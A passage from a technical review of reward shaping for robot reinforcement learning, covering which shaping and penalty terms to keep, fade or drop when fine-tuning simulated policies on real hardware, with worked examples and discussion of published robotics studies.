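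| Training | Blue | Diamond | Red | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0 | 0.7 | 1.05 | 0.35 |

In the second row, the values of blue and diamond stay at 0.7 because nothing in the second stage lowers them. In the third row, red already contributes 0.7 when the second stage begins, so red and cross share the remaining 0.7.

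The full model, in which some features can be easier to learn than others, predicted the agents' choices with an average error of 0.151, compared with 0.368 for random guessing. A version that left out the first stage had an error of 0.204, so the earlier training still mattered. A version that included both goals but left out their order had an error of 0.153, almost as low as the full model's.

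These results apply only partly to shaping. Brown and Young replaced one goal with another rather than removing a shaping term. They used one random seed per agent and tested only PPO in mazes. Most importantly, the second-stage mazes for these 108 agents did not contain the old goal, so preferring it never reduced their reward.

Hovering reduces the true reward, because an arm that hovers over the hole finishes late or not at all. Once the arm has some successes, fine-tuning on the true reward directly discourages hovering. A preference is more likely to survive if it doesn't reduce the reward in any of the real attempts. For example, if the hole is clear in every real attempt, the arm may learn to insert the peg promptly but still hover when something blocks the hole, where the engineer would want it to back away. Its success rate during fine-tuning would be the same with or without this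 preference. To find such a preference, the engineer would have to test the arm in situations that fine-tuning didn't include, as Brown and Young did with their pairs of objects.

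## Which reward terms should stay on during real fine-tuning?

The rewards that engineers write for simulation usually mix terms with different purposes, and some of those purposes still apply on the real robot. Setting every shaping weight to zero makes sense if all the terms besides the success reward are there only to help the policy learn.

### Guidance, regularisation and real costs

*Guidance* leads the policy towards the goal, as the alignment and depth scores do in the peg task. *Regularisation* favours a certain way of moving, often because engineers expect smooth, moderate motion to transfer better from the simulator. *Real costs* are outcomes the designer wants to avoid even when the attempt succeeds, such as a cracked sensor or a drained battery. Engineers often call all three shaping because they add them to the success reward in the same way.

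A term's formula doesn't determine which kind it is. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025) has two torque penalties, one of 5 per step when torque exceeds its limits and one of 0.003 times the size of any torque. A designer might want the first on every attempt, to protect the motors, and the second only to make the motion calmer. Freitag and colleagues add up three penalties, on changes in the action, changes in joint velocity and the size of the action. They justify the second by mechanical stress and the third by energy use, so both can represent things worth limiting on a real robot, although they share a label with the first, which penalises jerky commands.

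The true reward should include penalties for real harm, such as hardware damage. Suppose one policy inserts the peg in 95% of attempts but breaks a fingertip sensor in 2% of them, while a more careful policy succeeds in 90% and breaks nothing. The first policy is better if only success counts. But if breaking a sensor cancels the value of c successes, the first policy is worth 0.95 − 0.02c per attempt and the careful one is worth 0.90, so the careful one is better whenever c is above 2.5. Setting the damage term to zero when fine-tuning starts changes the task, and fine-tuning will then push the policy towards rougher behaviour.

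Breakage is too rare to be a good training signal, so engineers penalise something more frequent that tends to precede damage, such as a high contact force. This penalty may be too strict or too lax, but it stands in for real damage.

Hardware damage is easy to overlook in simulation, because simulated parts don't usually break. In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap for Athletic Loco-Manipulation*, Fey, Margolis and colleagues (2025) trained a 60 kg four-legged robot with an arm on its back to throw, lift and pull. During development, two links of the arm failed under the loads and a third bent slightly. The team reinforced the arm and, for the lifting task, added a penalty for bending the wrist away from its straight position to avoid damage.

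Engineers can also protect a robot without using the reward. Daneshmand and colleagues used a separate recovery policy, and Fey and colleagues capped the arm's total power. These measures limit damage, but if triggering them doesn't reduce the reward, the policy has little incentive to avoid it.

### What the penalties did for a real humanoid

The clearest evidence that regularisation matters on hardware comes from Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*. They trained a single policy in simulation for a humanoid robot with 29 joints. The training had no fixed task. Afterwards, the policy could follow a recorded motion, hold a pose or pursue a reward that someone chose later, without further training. Throughout the training, the reward included six penalties:

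| Penalty | Weight |
|---|---|
| Joints at their limits | −10 |
| Ankle roll | −4 |
| Feet slipping | −2 |
| Contact between parts of the body | −1 |
| Foot orientation | −0.4 |
| Abrupt changes in the action | −0.1 |

A separate critic estimated the future total of these penalties, and its output entered the policy's objective with a weight of 0.02.

When Li and colleagues trained a version without the penalties, its simulated scores for following motions, reaching poses and maximising rewards were very similar, and in some cases better. But removing the penalties made the real humanoid "highly unstable". They say the robot tended to use large control inputs, which led to behaviour the simulator did not model accurately, and placed its feet less precisely than in simulation, which led to unstable poses. The training curves fit this account, since action changes and foot orientation improved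 only when the reward penalised them.

Li and colleagues describe this instability but do not quantify it. They measured the complete model's tracking error, which averaged 1.14 on six real motions, compared with 0.80 in a simulator with randomised physics. A similar measurement without the penalties would have shown how much the penalties contributed.

The experiment also left the penalties out from the start of simulated training and involved no learning on the real robot, so it does not test switching them off for fine-tuning. It does show that a simulated score is a bad guide to which penalties a real robot needs. Part of the explanation would no longer apply during fine-tuning, because real data shows the effects of large control inputs, but the robot would have to fall to produce that data. A critic trained in simulation may also overestimate the value of violent motions, and a policy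 that follows it would try more of them. For a robot that can be damaged by falling, it seems safer to keep the penalties at first and relax them once real data covers faster motion.

Li and colleagues kept the penalties in a later adaptation step that resembles fine-tuning. They attached a 4 kg mass to the robot's torso and searched for a better input to the unchanged policy. The objective combined the penalties with a sparse reward for holding the right foot above 15 cm without unwanted contact. According to their method description, the search ran in a simulator. On the real robot, the original input led to a collision within 5 seconds, while the new one kept the robot balanced on one leg for over 15 seconds. They did not run the search without the penalties.

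### Replacing the objective and keeping the penalties

Fey and colleagues first trained a policy to follow random commands for the robot's velocity and gripper position. The reward was a tracking score plus auxiliary penalties that regularised and smoothed the motion. They then replaced the tracking score with a reward for an athletic task and kept the penalties at the same weights.

For throwing, the new reward was 20 times the ball's forward speed plus 20 times its upward speed, minus half the square of its sideways speed. The policy still received a hand-designed throwing motion as an input, but was no longer rewarded for following that motion during the throw. In 100 simulated throws, the resulting policy threw farther than both the original tracking policy and a policy trained from scratch, and it needed less peak leg power than the policy trained from scratch. The real robot then threw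 a 100 g ball about 20 m.

Both training phases ran in simulation, with a correction to the arm's motor torques learned from real recordings. The real robot only executed the finished policies. The task reward was dense, and the team did not test dropping the auxiliary terms. The work therefore shows that a policy can progress beyond its guidance while its penalties stay on, but it does not show that this is possible with scarce real data and a 0/1 reward.

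Some engineers strengthen the penalties during training. *Hold My Beer* (2025), a paper on gentle humanoid walking, multiplies all negative reward terms by a factor that starts at 0.5. The factor grows by 0.01% at a time while episodes last longer than 2.1 seconds, up to a maximum of 1, so the policy can learn the task first and smooth its motion later.

### Penalties may need new weights

A penalty kept at its simulation weight can be too large once the shaping rewards are removed. Suppose an insertion attempt takes 50 steps of movement, each with a penalty of 0.01. In simulation, this is small next to an alignment reward of 0.5 per step. On the real robot, the only other reward is 1 for success. If the policy succeeds in 30% of its first real attempts, the expected return of an attempt is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, ignoring discounting, while standing still returns 0. Fine-tuning would then teach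 the arm not to move. At a 90% success rate, the expected return would be 0.4, so the same weight would be harmless.

The engineer can raise the success reward or lower the penalties that only regularise. In this example, a success reward above 1.67 makes trying worthwhile at a 30% success rate. Penalties for damage or energy use should stay in proportion to the success reward, because that ratio represents how much of either a success is worth.

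Safety stops complicate the balance because they cut off future penalties as well as future rewards. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) enforces limits such as maximum joint torque by giving each violation some probability of ending the episode. Losing future rewards discourages violations, but if the rest of an attempt is worth −0.2, as for the arm above, the policy gains by triggering a stop. The paper addresses this by making every reward term non-negative, so that smooth motion earns a bounded bonus instead of jerky motion incurring a penalty.

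That solution has a drawback for the peg task, where success also ends the attempt. A bonus for every smooth step rewards the arm for taking longer, as the earlier bonus for hovering did. Penalties are therefore safer when success ends the attempt, provided that trying still yields more reward than standing still or triggering a stop.

### The case for keeping guidance

A 0/1 reward doesn't identify which part of a long attempt went wrong. In *FlowDPG*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters, using two real robot arms that put a pair of earbuds into their case. The task has eight stages: grasping the case, opening it, grasping and inserting each earbud, closing the case and placing it. The initial policy, trained to imitate human demonstrations, completed the whole task in 64% of attempts.

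They then improved the policy with reinforcement learning, first on the demonstrations and then on the robots' own attempts. The reward had three terms: a *progress* term equal to the change in a learned progress score, a *stage* term that gave a fixed bonus for each new stage, and a *terminal* term that rewarded success at the end.

| Reward | Completed the task |
|---|---|
| All three terms | 92% |
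| Without the progress term | 80% |
| Without the stage term | 76% |
| Terminal term only | 60% |

Shi and colleagues attribute the drops in performance to what the critic can learn from each reward. Their method shifts each action in the direction that increases the critic's estimate. Without the progress term, the reward barely distinguishes actions within a stage, so the estimate gives little guidance on how to shift them. Without the stage term, the estimate is not much higher for finishing a stage than for hovering near its end. With only the terminal term, the policy often skipped the earbuds and placed the closed case straight away. The closed case looks much the same before the robot opens it as after the robot has put the earbuds in, so the critic could easily confuse the two states.

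The paper's main comparison used 25 attempts per method, and all of these percentages are possible with 25 attempts. If the reward test also used 25, the gap between 92% and 60% is eight attempts, which is unlikely to be chance. The gap between 80% and 76% and the apparent drop from 64% to 60% are only one attempt each.

The terminal-only result is still surprising, because a policy that succeeds in 64% of attempts has plenty of successes to learn from. A high success rate evidently isn't enough when the task is long and the critic can't tell important states apart. In such a task, guidance also supplies information missing from the critic's inputs. However, the result provides little evidence about bias from simulation, because the initial policy came from demonstrations.

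Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OMNITACTUNE*, also kept guidance on real hardware. A frozen policy proposed each action from camera data, and a second policy learned small corrections using touch sensors in the gripper. The dense reward for each step was

(reach + 0.5 × grasp + 2 × motion) / 3.5

where each part lies between 0 and 1. The first part scores closeness to the object and the second detects firm contact. The third measures how far the object has moved through 30 subgoals along a predicted path. Excessive contact brought a penalty and ended the attempt, and an operator gave a reward of 1 for success.

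Across four tasks, this system raised success rates from 5–40% to 85–100% in 40 to 80 minutes. On peg insertion, where success rose from 40% to 100%, Yu and colleagues found that removing any component of the reward slowed learning and lowered final performance. They show this as learning curves for that one task, so the size of each effect is less clear than in the earbud experiment. The penalty for excessive contact also reflects a real harm, since they list wear on the fragile touch sensors as a limitation.

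Their reward appears to favour hovering just short of the last subgoal. An arm that grips the peg there earns about 0.70 per step, so two steps earn more than the success reward. The final policy succeeded anyway, probably because the learned corrections were limited to 15% of the full action range and the frozen policy kept moving the arm towards insertion. A learner that controlled the whole action might have learned to stop short.

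### What guidance costs on hardware

Two teams had to do considerable work before their robots could earn a dense reward. Yu and colleagues needed a calibrated depth camera for their motion score, along with several pre-trained vision models to find and track points on the object and a path predictor that they fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations per task. Shi and colleagues had to train a progress predictor on data with stage labels.

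Penalties on the robot's own motion are much easier to measure on real data than object distances. Freitag and colleagues' three penalties depend only on the commands and the joint velocities, which a robot arm normally records anyway. The tilt of a foot can be calculated from the joint angles and the orientation of the body. *Towards Bridging the Gap between Large-Scale Pretraining and Efficient Finetuning* (2026) fine-tunes a humanoid policy with a penalty on the squared roll angle of each foot, calculated directly from the state that a learned physics model predicts. Difficulty of measurement is therefore a good reason to drop object-distance rewards, but rarely a reason to drop penalties on joint motion.

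Measurement errors can also cancel most of the benefit of a dense reward. This happened when Luo and colleagues computed one from camera estimates, whose errors were far larger than the clearance in most insertion tasks.

A policy may also learn to exploit errors in a learned reward or critic. In the earbud task, the critic's average score for the policy's actions rose from 32.8 to 37.7 during training, while the human demonstrations scored 33.6. Shi and colleagues point out that such a rise could come from real improvement or from exploiting the critic's errors. Their independent evidence that the policy improved is its higher success rate. New attempts on the robot correct the critic's errors only if the progress predictor remains accurate in the new situations.

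The robot could in principle also exploit their stage bonus by repeatedly opening and closing the case, because the bonus rewards each advance but deducts nothing when the robot returns to an earlier stage. Rewarding the change in stage number, with a deduction for moving back, would prevent this. Potential-based guidance includes such a deduction by design, and one way to obtain it is to learn the potentials in simulation.

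A policy can also exploit a penalty on something worth reducing for its own sake, such as power use, if a model has to estimate it. *Fine-Tuning Hard-to-Simulate Objectives for Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) reduces a four-legged robot's total power use, which simulators predict poorly. The method trains a model of power use on real measurements, then updates the policy in simulation against that model. It limits the size of each update so that the policy stays where the model is reliable, then collects new real data and repeats. Candidate policies must pass a final evaluation on the real robot. The same precautions would suit a learned progress score.

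### A test for each term

A term belongs in the true reward if the engineer would still want it even when the policy already succeeded every time, because it then expresses part of what the engineer wants. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) starts from a similar idea. Its method is to list a task's fundamental objectives, find measurable quantities that capture them, and set the weights by asking people which outcomes they prefer. Such comparisons could also help decide how many successes would offset a broken sensor.

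| Term and its purpose | Still wanted at 100% success? | During real fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the hole, to guide the arm | No | Drop, unless accurate and needed for learning |
| Excess contact force, to prevent damage | Yes | Keep |
| Power use, to save the battery | Yes | Keep, using real measurements |
| Abrupt actions, to protect the gears | Yes | Keep |
| Abrupt actions, to stay where the simulator is accurate | No | Keep at first, then relax |
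| Pole angle, to hold the pole vertical | Yes | Keep |

The two rows on abrupt actions have the same formula but different answers, so engineers need to record each term's purpose as well as its weight. The last row comes from the pole-balancing experiment by Lange and colleagues, where part of the shaping term belonged in the true reward.

A term that fails the test can still help the policy learn, as the progress score did in the earbud task. It should stay only if its errors are small compared with the task's tolerance and the policy can't collect it by hovering or going in circles.

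## Is it better to fade shaping out than to cut it off?

Once engineers know which shaping terms to drop, they can remove them all at once or *anneal* them, which means lowering their weight gradually. The experimental support for annealing is weak because none of the experiments below compares a gradual decline with an abrupt cut on the same training budget. Small worked examples are therefore a better guide to when a gradual decline could help.

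With a changing weight, the training reward is

r + λ(t)F

where F is the part of the reward that the engineer wants to remove and t measures how far training has gone. These are the main schedules:

| Schedule | Weight λ |
|---|---|
| Step | 1 until a chosen moment, then 0 |
| Linear | Falls steadily from 1 to 0 between two chosen moments |
| Success-based | Falls as the recent success rate rises, for example 1 minus that rate |

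There is no general rule for how fast λ should fall. Bahrpeyma lists schedules as one of twelve families of methods for adapting rewards during training, and says the relationship between adaptation speed and learner stability is unresolved.

### The weight at which the best policy changes

In the hovering example with a bonus of 0.2 per step and γ = 0.9, hovering forever is worth 2λ and finishing is worth 1. The best policy therefore changes at λ = 0.5.

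| λ | Hover for ever | Finish now | Cost of waiting one step before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −0.10 (a gain) |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.05 (a gain) |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |

Training rewards the wrong behaviour while λ is above 0.5. Once λ falls below that, finishing is already the best policy, and lowering λ further only increases its advantage over hovering. A linear decline over 50 attempts therefore spends the first 25 teaching the arm to hover. If the arm still succeeds in 10% of its attempts after that, the chance of no success in the remaining 25 is 7%, compared with 0.5% in 50 attempts after an immediate cut. The attempts just after the threshold also teach the arm little, because at λ = 0.45 waiting a step lowers the return by only 0.01.

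For the clumsy arm described earlier, trying is worth only 0.4, so λ must fall further, to below 0.2, before trying is better than hovering. With the same linear decline, that would take 40 of the 50 attempts.

When a shaping term favours the wrong behaviour, fading it out helps only if enough training remains after its weight falls below the threshold and the policy is still random enough to try finishing. An engineer who can estimate the threshold can more simply start with a weight below it. With λ fixed at 0.4, an arm that inserts reliably does best by finishing throughout training.

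A schedule based on success rate can leave λ stuck above the threshold. An arm that always hovers never succeeds, so λ stays at 1 and hovering stays the best policy. The schedule can also favor hovering when the arm's attempts sometimes succeed. If λ = 1 − p, where p is the success rate, trying is worth p and hovering is worth 2(1 − p), so trying is better only when p is above two thirds.

### What a gradual decline does for the critic

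Fading out the shaping gradually can protect the critic even when the shaping is potential-based and so never changes the best policy. In the earlier two-state chain, with potentials of 0.2 and 0.5, removing the shaping all at once made the critic rank staying above advancing after its first update.

Suppose instead that the engineer lowers λ by δ after the critic has fully adapted to the previous weight. This reduces the reward for advancing by 0.25δ and raises the reward for staying by 0.02δ, so after the first update, advancing's lead falls from 0.09 to 0.09 − 0.27δ. A full cut (δ = 1) puts staying ahead by 0.18, while a reduction of 0.1 leaves advancing ahead by 0.063. Any reduction smaller than 1/3 preserves the order, provided the critic has time to adapt before the next one. Adapting takes two full updates in the chain and more in longer tasks.

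Adding the potential back to the critic's values solves the same problem in one step, so a gradual decline is mainly useful to engineers who can't make that correction. Fading out the hovering bonus doesn't help in the same way. Even after an immediate cut, the critic in that example takes seven full updates to rank finishing above hovering. With γ = 0.99 and a bonus of 0.02, which also makes hovering worth 2, it takes 69. Lowering λ in stages would take even longer.

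### Keeping guidance out of the critic

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, avoid the critic problem by never adding the shaping term to the reward. Their method, *policy-invariant explicit shaping*, trains one table of values on the true reward alone and another on the advice, which can be any bounded reward function. When the agent isn't exploring, it picks the action with the highest

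Q(s, a) + ξA(s, a)

where Q is the value under the true reward, A is the value under the advice and ξ is a weight. The weight starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, so the advice has no influence after C episodes.

For a hovering arm, Q is 0 for hovering and 1 for finishing, while A is 2 for hovering and 0 for finishing. The arm hovers as long as 2ξ is above 1, so the threshold for ξ is again 0.5. This time, though, Q needs no correction when the advice ends. If the engineer sets ξ to 0 at any point, the arm chooses to finish at its next step. This works only if Q is already accurate for finishing, so the arm must have tried finishing occasionally while the advice favoured hovering.

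Of these experiments, those by Behboudian and colleagues came closest to comparing a fade with a cut, by testing several speeds of decline. On a grid of four squares, they tried C = 5, 10, 20 and 50. The fastest decline was best for advice that led away from the goal, and the slowest was best for advice that led towards it. Both results are at the edge of the range, so an immediate cut might have been even better for the bad advice. On a 20-by-20 grid and a cart-pole, both with good advice, they tried values from 50 to 300 and found C = 100 and C = 200 best.

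The right fading speed therefore depends on how good the advice is, which an engineer may not know in advance. Trying several speeds is practical in simulation but difficult on a robot. The method also needs both sets of values to choose an action, so copying only a policy network to the robot isn't enough. A learner with a policy network could apply the same idea by including both critics' estimates in the policy's objective, as *BFM-Zero* does with its separate critic for penalties.

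### Fading towards a potential-based term

A schedule doesn't have to end at zero. In 2017, Clavera, Held and Abbeel, in *Policy Transfer via Modularity*, trained a simulated robot arm to push a block to a target, using a method they call *reward guiding*. The shaping term at training iteration i is

γ(i)φ(s′) − φ(s), with γ(i) = γ(1 − e^(−i/τ))

where τ sets the speed of the change. The score φ is higher when the gripper is near the block and when gripper, block and target are in line. Rearranged, the term becomes

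[γφ(s′) − φ(s)] − γe^(−i/τ)φ(s′)

The part in brackets is ordinary potential-based shaping, which can't change the best policy. The rest is an extra reward on every step that can change it, but the weight of this reward shrinks towards zero, leaving only the potential-based shaping.

As printed, the extra part rewards the arm for being far from the block, since φ is higher near the block and the sign is negative. The score is meant to bring the gripper to the block, so the published sign may be a mistake.

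Clavera and colleagues report that reward guiding reached the final accuracy of ordinary potential-based shaping in 40% of the training iterations, and that it also did better than adding the same scores at a fixed weight. Training took 15,000 iterations of 50,000 steps each, or 750 million in total. A real arm taking five commands a second would need nearly five years to complete that many steps, so the speed-up is relevant to training in simulation, not to a short run on a robot.

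### Letting results set the weight

Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *LAGEA*, tie the weight to the agent's progress. After each attempt by a simulated robot arm, a model that processes images and text writes a short diagnosis of what went wrong. The system turns the diagnosis and the goal into a dense score for each step, with a weight of

ρ_min + (ρ_max − ρ_min)(1 − P)

where P is the larger of two numbers. One is a running average of the success rate. The other is the square of the fraction of steps in the training batch that moved closer to the goal. If 60% of steps show progress, P is at least 0.36 even without any successes, so the weight can fall before the arm first succeeds. An arm that only hovers makes no progress and has no successes, so its weight stays at the maximum.

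Hovering is still unattractive because the total reward for a step without success is always negative. The task reward for such a step is −1, and the dense score adds less than 1 because it is at most 1 and its weight is always below 1. This would also be true with a constant weight below 1. The method applies the dense score only on steps without success, and it never removes the score completely because ρ_min is above zero.

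Chowdhury and colleagues' method succeeded in 70.4% of attempts on average across ten simulated tasks with varying goals, compared with 64.6% for the best earlier method. With fixed goals, the figures were 80% and 76%. Every method scored 0% on peg insertion. They also removed parts of the reward one at a time, including the schedule, and each removal lowered performance substantially. The schedule helped in their system, but a well-chosen constant weight might have helped as much.

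Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, learn the weight on the shaping reward F. Their training reward is r + z(s, a)F(s, a), where z is a learned function that can give each state and action a different weight. Training alternates between improving the policy on the shaped reward and adjusting z in the direction that should make the resulting policy earn more true reward.

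They tested this method on a simulated cart-pole with a harmful shaping term, which penalised the agent for pushing in the direction that straightens the pole. The learned weights on this term became negative, which turned the penalty into a reward. Two of the three versions of the method then kept the pole up for about 180 of 200 steps, close to the result without any shaping. When the harmful term had a fixed weight of 1, performance stayed low. When the shaping term was helpful, the weights rose from 1 to as much as 1.8, so the method doesn't necessarily fade shaping out.

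A single learned weight worked better than the full function when the shaping helped everywhere or hurt everywhere. The full function worked better when the shaping helped in some states and hurt in others.

Learning the shaping weight requires regular feedback from the true reward. In the cart-pole task, an untrained agent gets this feedback whenever the pole falls. A hovering arm with a 0/1 reward gets none, so there is no signal for whether to raise or lower the weight.

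### How much annealing added in a recent test

In *AtomicRL*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test of a linear decline. They fine-tuned a large pre-trained robot policy on ten long manipulation tasks in simulation. A learned model estimated how many subtasks the robot had completed and how far it had got with the current one. The potential Φ was the completed fraction of the whole task, and the dense reward was γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

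They trained with PPO and with their own variant, SAPO, which reduces how much a failed subtask counts against the successful ones before it. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Reward | PPO | SAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 78.2 | 87.8 |
| With a reward for each subtask | 80.2 | 89.4 |
| With dense progress, constant weight | 81.8 | 89.0 |
| With dense progress, linear decline | Not reported | 89.6 |

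Denser rewards kept improving the results with PPO, but with SAPO the dense reward did slightly worse than the subtask reward. Zhang and colleagues suggest that dense rewards help a weak policy explore, but later dilute the success signal and draw the policy towards local gains. They added the linear decline for this reason.

The differences are too small to confirm that explanation. Each percentage comes from 500 attempts, so the dense reward did worse than the subtask reward by two attempts, and annealing did better than a constant weight by three. At a success rate near 89%, each percentage has a standard error of about 1.4 points from chance alone, so annealing's 0.6-point gain is compatible with no effect. Changing from PPO to SAPO made a much larger difference, of 7 to 10 points.

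The dense reward had a flaw that annealing could correct. Zhang and colleagues set the shaping reward to zero on the last step of each episode, including when time runs out. As Grześ explained, this doesn't make potential-based shaping safe, because the agent keeps the potential it had just before the end. Suppose the shaping weight is 1, and ignore discounting. A policy that always stalls just before completing the task earns almost 1. A policy that succeeds half the time and achieves nothing otherwise earns about the same on average, since each success earns 1 from the task and almost 1 from shaping. Lowering the weight to zero removes the reward for stalling. Subtracting the remaining potential on the last step would also remove it, and needs no schedule.

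### Fading in simulation or on real data

An engineer can finish fading out the shaping before transfer or do it on the real robot. None of these studies faded shaping on real data. Clavera and colleagues trained their policy entirely in simulation. On a real robot, without further learning, it pushed the block to within 2 cm of the target from 14 of 20 starting positions. They attribute the failures to poor estimates of the block's position. Zhang and colleagues also did all their reinforcement learning in simulation before testing on a real robot. The other three studies did not use a real robot.

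Fading out the shaping in simulation makes problems easier to diagnose, because the reward changes while the dynamics stay the same. If the success rate drops, the cause is the new reward or the extra training, and the engineer can easily try another schedule. If the policy still hovers after the shaping is gone, the engineer can detect this by counting successes in simulation, before the robot makes any attempts. The critic also has time to adapt to the true reward before the transfer.

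Fading shaping out on real data requires the robot to keep measuring F until its weight reaches zero. Engineers often drop distance terms because they are hard to measure on the real robot, and fading them out brings that problem back. Fading also uses up real attempts while the shaping term may still reward the wrong behaviour.

When the shaping bonus is faded out on the robot, stored data delays its removal. Suppose the bonus's weight λ falls linearly from 1 to 0, and the replay buffer keeps every transition from that period with its original reward. When λ reaches 0, the average weight in the buffer is still 0.5, the break-even point in the hovering example. The learner would have to collect the same amount of data again, without the bonus, to lower the average to 0.25. Relabelling the stored rewards with the current λ avoids this delay.

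Fading shaping out during fine-tuning on real data could still suit penalties that an engineer keeps at first and then relaxes, such as the one on abrupt actions. For terms that only guide the arm to the goal, there is a stronger case for completing the fade in simulation.

Simulated attempts can be slow, however. Larchenko (2026), in *Learning to Fold*, describes a cloth simulator in which one attempt took about 30 seconds. Collecting the final dataset of roughly 12,500 attempts one at a time would have taken more than 100 hours, so Larchenko ran several simulations in parallel.

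### Which checkpoint to transfer

Training in simulation produces a series of *checkpoints*, or saved copies of the policy, and the last one isn't necessarily the best to transfer. Larchenko's system competed in the LeHome Challenge 2026, a contest to fold clothes with two robot arms. It placed first among 62 teams in the simulated round, with a 79.63% success rate, and second in the final on a real robot.

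For the real round, Larchenko deliberately started from a late checkpoint rather than the latest, because the latest ones were the most specialised to the simulator. This specialisation extended to how camera images were resized. The policy normally shrank each image to 224 by 224 pixels in one step. Shrinking it in two steps made almost no visible difference but significantly lowered the success rate in simulation.

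Larchenko also disabled the parts of the system that depended on information from the simulator, including those that predicted distances between points on the garment and those that estimated how good each action was. Larchenko kept the parts that predicted actions, the type of garment and the progress of the fold.

This is only an analogy for removing shaping rewards, because the real phase had no reward. The policy instead imitated human demonstrations and corrections, and replays of successful simulated attempts. Larchenko had little time for controlled comparisons and did not measure how much the earlier checkpoint helped.

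The simulated reward in the same project did not need fading. The policy earned partial reward during an attempt, for example 0.5 for reaching an intermediate fold. If the attempt failed, the system subtracted everything the policy had earned, spreading the subtraction over the steps after the best point. The total before discounting was therefore always 1 for success and 0 for failure. A policy that stopped at the intermediate fold would gain nothing overall, so there was no bonus to remove later.

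If λ falls below the threshold only near the end of simulated training, even a checkpoint from shortly before the end may still produce hovering. An engineer who wants a less specialised policy can finish fading the shaping sooner, save several checkpoints afterwards, and compare their success rates on the true reward in simulators with altered friction, lighting or camera positions.

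## What can be carried over from simulation instead of the shaped policy?

Besides a final policy, training in simulation produces a value function, earlier policies that behave in different ways, and enough data to train a *world model*, a network that predicts what follows from an action. Engineers can transfer these alongside the shaped policy or in its place. The four methods below differ most in whether the transferred parts estimate how good a state is. If they do, those estimates can still reflect a shaping term after the engineer has set its weight to zero.

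### Simulated values as a potential

Yin and colleagues call their method *Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning*. It freezes the value function from simulation, V_sim, and uses it as the potential in a new reward for the real robot:

r(s) + γV_sim(s′) − V_sim(s)

The robot earns extra reward for moving to a state from which the simulated policy would have done well. By the invariance theorem, this can't change the best policy if the learner maximises its return over an unlimited attempt. Yin and colleagues deliberately give up that guarantee by maximising only the next H steps, which add up to

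r(s₀) + γr(s₁) + … + γᴴ⁻¹r(s_H₋₁) + γᴴV_sim(s_H) − V_sim(s₀)

No action affects V_sim(s₀), but V_sim(s_H) depends on where the robot is after H steps. This leftover potential guides the robot here, although a similar one caused hovering by mistake in the earlier example with a time limit. The robot only has to learn from real data how to reach a highly valued state within H steps, and the simulated values stand in for all later rewards.

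With H = 1, the policy picks the action with the best immediate reward plus discounted value of the next state. As H grows, the weight γᴴ on V_sim(s_H) shrinks and the objective approaches the ordinary return, but this happens slowly. At γ = 0.99, the weight is 0.96 at H = 4 and still 0.5 at H = 69. Yin and colleagues used H = 1 with SAC and H = 4 with a planning algorithm called TD-MPC2, so almost everything in the objective beyond the next second came from the simulated values. *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real-World With Simulation Guided Fine-Tuning*, a set of slides on the method by Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, describes the drawback as a "small bias in learned policy".

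Whether the bias is small depends on V_sim. Yin and colleagues call V_sim *improvable* if, in every state,

max_a E[γV_sim(s′)] − V_sim(s) ≥ −r(s)

where the expectation uses the real dynamics. In other words, some real action always gives a reward plus discounted next value of at least V_sim(s). In the simulator this is true by definition, because the simulated policy's own actions achieve it. Their example for the real world is a pendulum with a motor, where the simulator leaves out some of the friction. If the motor can cancel that friction, the real pendulum can follow every simulated motion using different torques, and V_sim is improvable even though the dynamics differ a lot.

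Let ε be the largest difference between V_sim and the best real values, and α the error of the dynamics model that the robot learns from real data. If V_sim is improvable and H is small, the learned policy falls short of the best real policy by at most

γᴴε + αHγ/(1 − γ)

up to constant factors. The earlier bound that Yin and colleagues compare this with does not assume improvability, and its first term is γᴴε/(1 − γᴴ). At γ = 0.99 and H = 4, that is about 24ε instead of 0.96ε. The second term grows with H, which is a reason to keep H short. But it is also large. With α = 0.01 it comes to about 4 in the same example, four times the value of a success reward of 1. The theorem explains why a short horizon can work better than it does to predict how well a robot will perform.

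Yin and colleagues consider improvability a mild condition, arguing that the simulator usually gets the order of states right. But the right order isn't enough to satisfy the formula, because adding a positive constant c to V_sim lowers the left side by (1 − γ)c without changing the order. If the condition holds in every state, applying it repeatedly shows that some real policy earns at least V_sim(s) from each state s. The condition therefore can't hold in every state if the simulator is too optimistic, for instance if even the best real policy needs more hammer blows than the simulated one did.

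The method still worked well on the robot. The successes reported earlier include pushing a towel and a soft ball that the simulator represented as a rigid puck. The method did better than ordinary fine-tuning with SAC, TD-MPC2 or IQL (an algorithm designed for learning from stored data), and better than RLPD, which trains a new policy with the help of stored data.

The most informative baseline, SAC with the same reshaped reward but without the short horizon, also did worse. Yin and colleagues conclude that the robot needs both the reshaped reward and the short horizon. The comparison doesn't isolate the horizon, because their SAC version also trained on imagined next states from a learned dynamics model, five for each real state in a batch. In separate tests between two simulators, changing the horizon H hardly mattered for a walking robot but mattered a lot for inserting a peg on a rope,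 where a longer horizon helped. That fits the theory, since simulated values should be least reliable when a task requires precise contact.

### When the simulated values include shaping

Yin and colleagues kept their dense reward on the real robot. In hammering, the reward is −10 times the nail's remaining distance. In pushing, it includes penalties for the gripper's distance from the back of the puck and the puck's distance from the goal. The results show that a value function can remain useful when the dynamics change, but not that it can remain useful when shaping is removed.

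If an engineer trains V_sim on a shaped reward and then uses only the true reward for r on the robot, the robot can choose the wrong action. In the two-state chain from earlier, one-step lookahead with the shaped critic ranks staying above advancing, so the robot stays. Updating the critic on real data soon corrects this error, but if the critic is frozen, the error remains however much data the robot collects.

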